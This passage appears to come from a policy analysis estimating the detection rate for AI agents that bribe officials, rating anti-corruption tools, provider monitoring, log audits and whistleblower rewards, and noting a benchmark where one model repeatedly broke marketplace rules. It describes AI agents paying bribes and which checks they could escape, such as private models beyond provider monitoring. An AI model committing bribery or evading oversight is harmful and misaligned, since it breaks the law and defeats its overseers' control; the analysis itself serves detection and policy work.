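Prosecutors who can't prove a bribe may be able to prove another offence, such as false accounting by a company that recorded the payment as a consultant's fee. The OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026) reports that by the end of 2024 countries had punished at least 96 individuals and 128 companies in criminal proceedings for offences connected with foreign bribery, such as false accounting and money laundering. The figures for 2021 were 76 and 109.

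### Which tools carry over

The table compares how well each tool would work against an AI buyer with how well it works against a human one. A tool that would work equally well against both may still be weak.

| Tool | What it needs | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of permits and contracts | Published criteria and records of each decision | Fully |
| Red flags in tenders | Complete tender data | Fully, though an AI could help officials avoid them |
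| Checks on officials' wealth | Honest declarations or access to bank data | Fully |
| Complaints by competitors | Rivals who see that they have lost out | Fully |
| Informers among recipients and intermediaries | People who know about the deal and feel safe talking | Fully |
| Know-your-customer checks and ownership registers | A person or company behind the account | Partly: they identify the company but not the agent |
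| Suspicious transaction reports | A payment that is unusual for the customer | Partly: agents may make unusual payments routine |
| Self-reports by companies | Someone in the company who discovers the bribe | Partly |
| Donation reports | Donors who are the real source of the money | Partly: they don't show who chose the candidate |
| Whistleblowers on the payer's side | A colleague who knows | Hardly, if the agent acts alone |
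| Lobbying registers | Human lobbyists and substantial spending | Hardly, if the agent does the lobbying |
| First-digit tests for invented figures | Human habits in making up numbers | Hardly |

The tools that keep their full value against an AI system are those that examine the decision or the recipient, or that rely on people outside the payer's company. Tools that examine the payer lose some or most of their value.

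### What would raise the estimate most

Each row below changes one part of the middle estimate. The last column is for a buyer that runs its model on a private computer, so no provider can see its activity or have records of it to search.

| Change | Typical AI buyer | Buyer with a private model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 5% |
| Providers search for bribery and report it | 27% | 5% |
| Providers search for linked copies after a first case | 25% | 5% |
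| Rewards and protection for people who report a bribe | 20% | 18% |
| Independent auditors read a sample of agents' logs | 11% | 9% |
| Auditors check a quarter of permit decisions | 11% | 10% |
| Authorities become twice as good at catching bribers | 10% | 9% |
| Staff approve every payment to a new recipient | 9% | 8% |

(The figure for linked copies assumes that the agent belongs to a group of about twenty that all pay bribes. The figure for permit audits assumes that one audit in five of a corrupt decision uncovers the bribe.)

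Provider monitoring gives the largest gain in detection but is also the easiest to escape, since a buyer can switch to a private model. It would also intrude on innocent customers' privacy. Suppose one agent in 10,000 arranges a bribe, and a provider's software flags half of those agents and only 0.1 per cent of the innocent ones. About 20 of every 21 flags would be false, and someone would have to read a customer's private business messages to check each one.

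Rewards and protection for recipients and intermediaries who come forward raise the estimate almost as much, and they work nearly as well when the buyer uses a private model. They look like the best choice for a government that could make only one change, though the estimated gain depends on a guess about how many people would come forward. Combined with provider monitoring, they would raise the typical buyer's risk of detection to about 37 per cent.

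Staff approval adds little to the chance of detection in this calculation, which assumes only that approval restores the self-reports lost to automation. Its main benefit is that it can stop a bribe before the money leaves, which a detection rate doesn't measure. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru recommend human oversight of high-impact actions by AI agents in government, along with logs that outsiders can audit. Both would make as much sense for an agent that spends a company's money.

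### Whether human rates apply at all

The calculation takes its starting detection rate from large companies that bribed foreign officials between 1975 and 2010. AI buyers might approach different officials, pay smaller sums and choose favours that human fixers never thought worth the trouble, so this rate could be far too high or too low for them.

The recipient, however, is still human, and much of the remaining detection rate for human buyers comes from sources that can lead to recipients, such as police work and requests from foreign investigators.

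The estimate also depends less on the human rate than it may seem. Setting that rate to zero would lower the middle estimate from 6.5 to 3 per cent, and nearly doubling it would raise the estimate to 9.5 per cent. Without the human evidence, the estimate would still be in the low single digits, but it would rest only on guesses about logs, providers and informers.

### Whether an AI buyer would be clumsy

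The estimate also assumes that an AI buyer is about as careful as a human one, but some agents clearly aren't careful. In *Business Arena*, DeepSeek V4 Pro broke the marketplace's rules an average of 17.4 times and paid $39,650 in fines. An agent that careless might offer a bribe in an email that a whole committee can read, so the detection rate for such agents could be many times higher than 6.5 per cent.

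But GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash had almost no violations in the same test. Weaker models seem to be clumsier, so any help that clumsiness gives investigators will probably shrink as models improve.

The cases investigators detect could also mislead them about how AI buyers behave. Suppose half of AI buyers are clumsy, with a 30 per cent chance of detection, and half are careful, with a 3 per cent chance. Investigators would catch 16.5 per cent of all buyers, but ten of every eleven they caught would be clumsy. Anyone studying those cases would conclude that AI buyers make obvious mistakes, and might design new detection tools to look for those mistakes.
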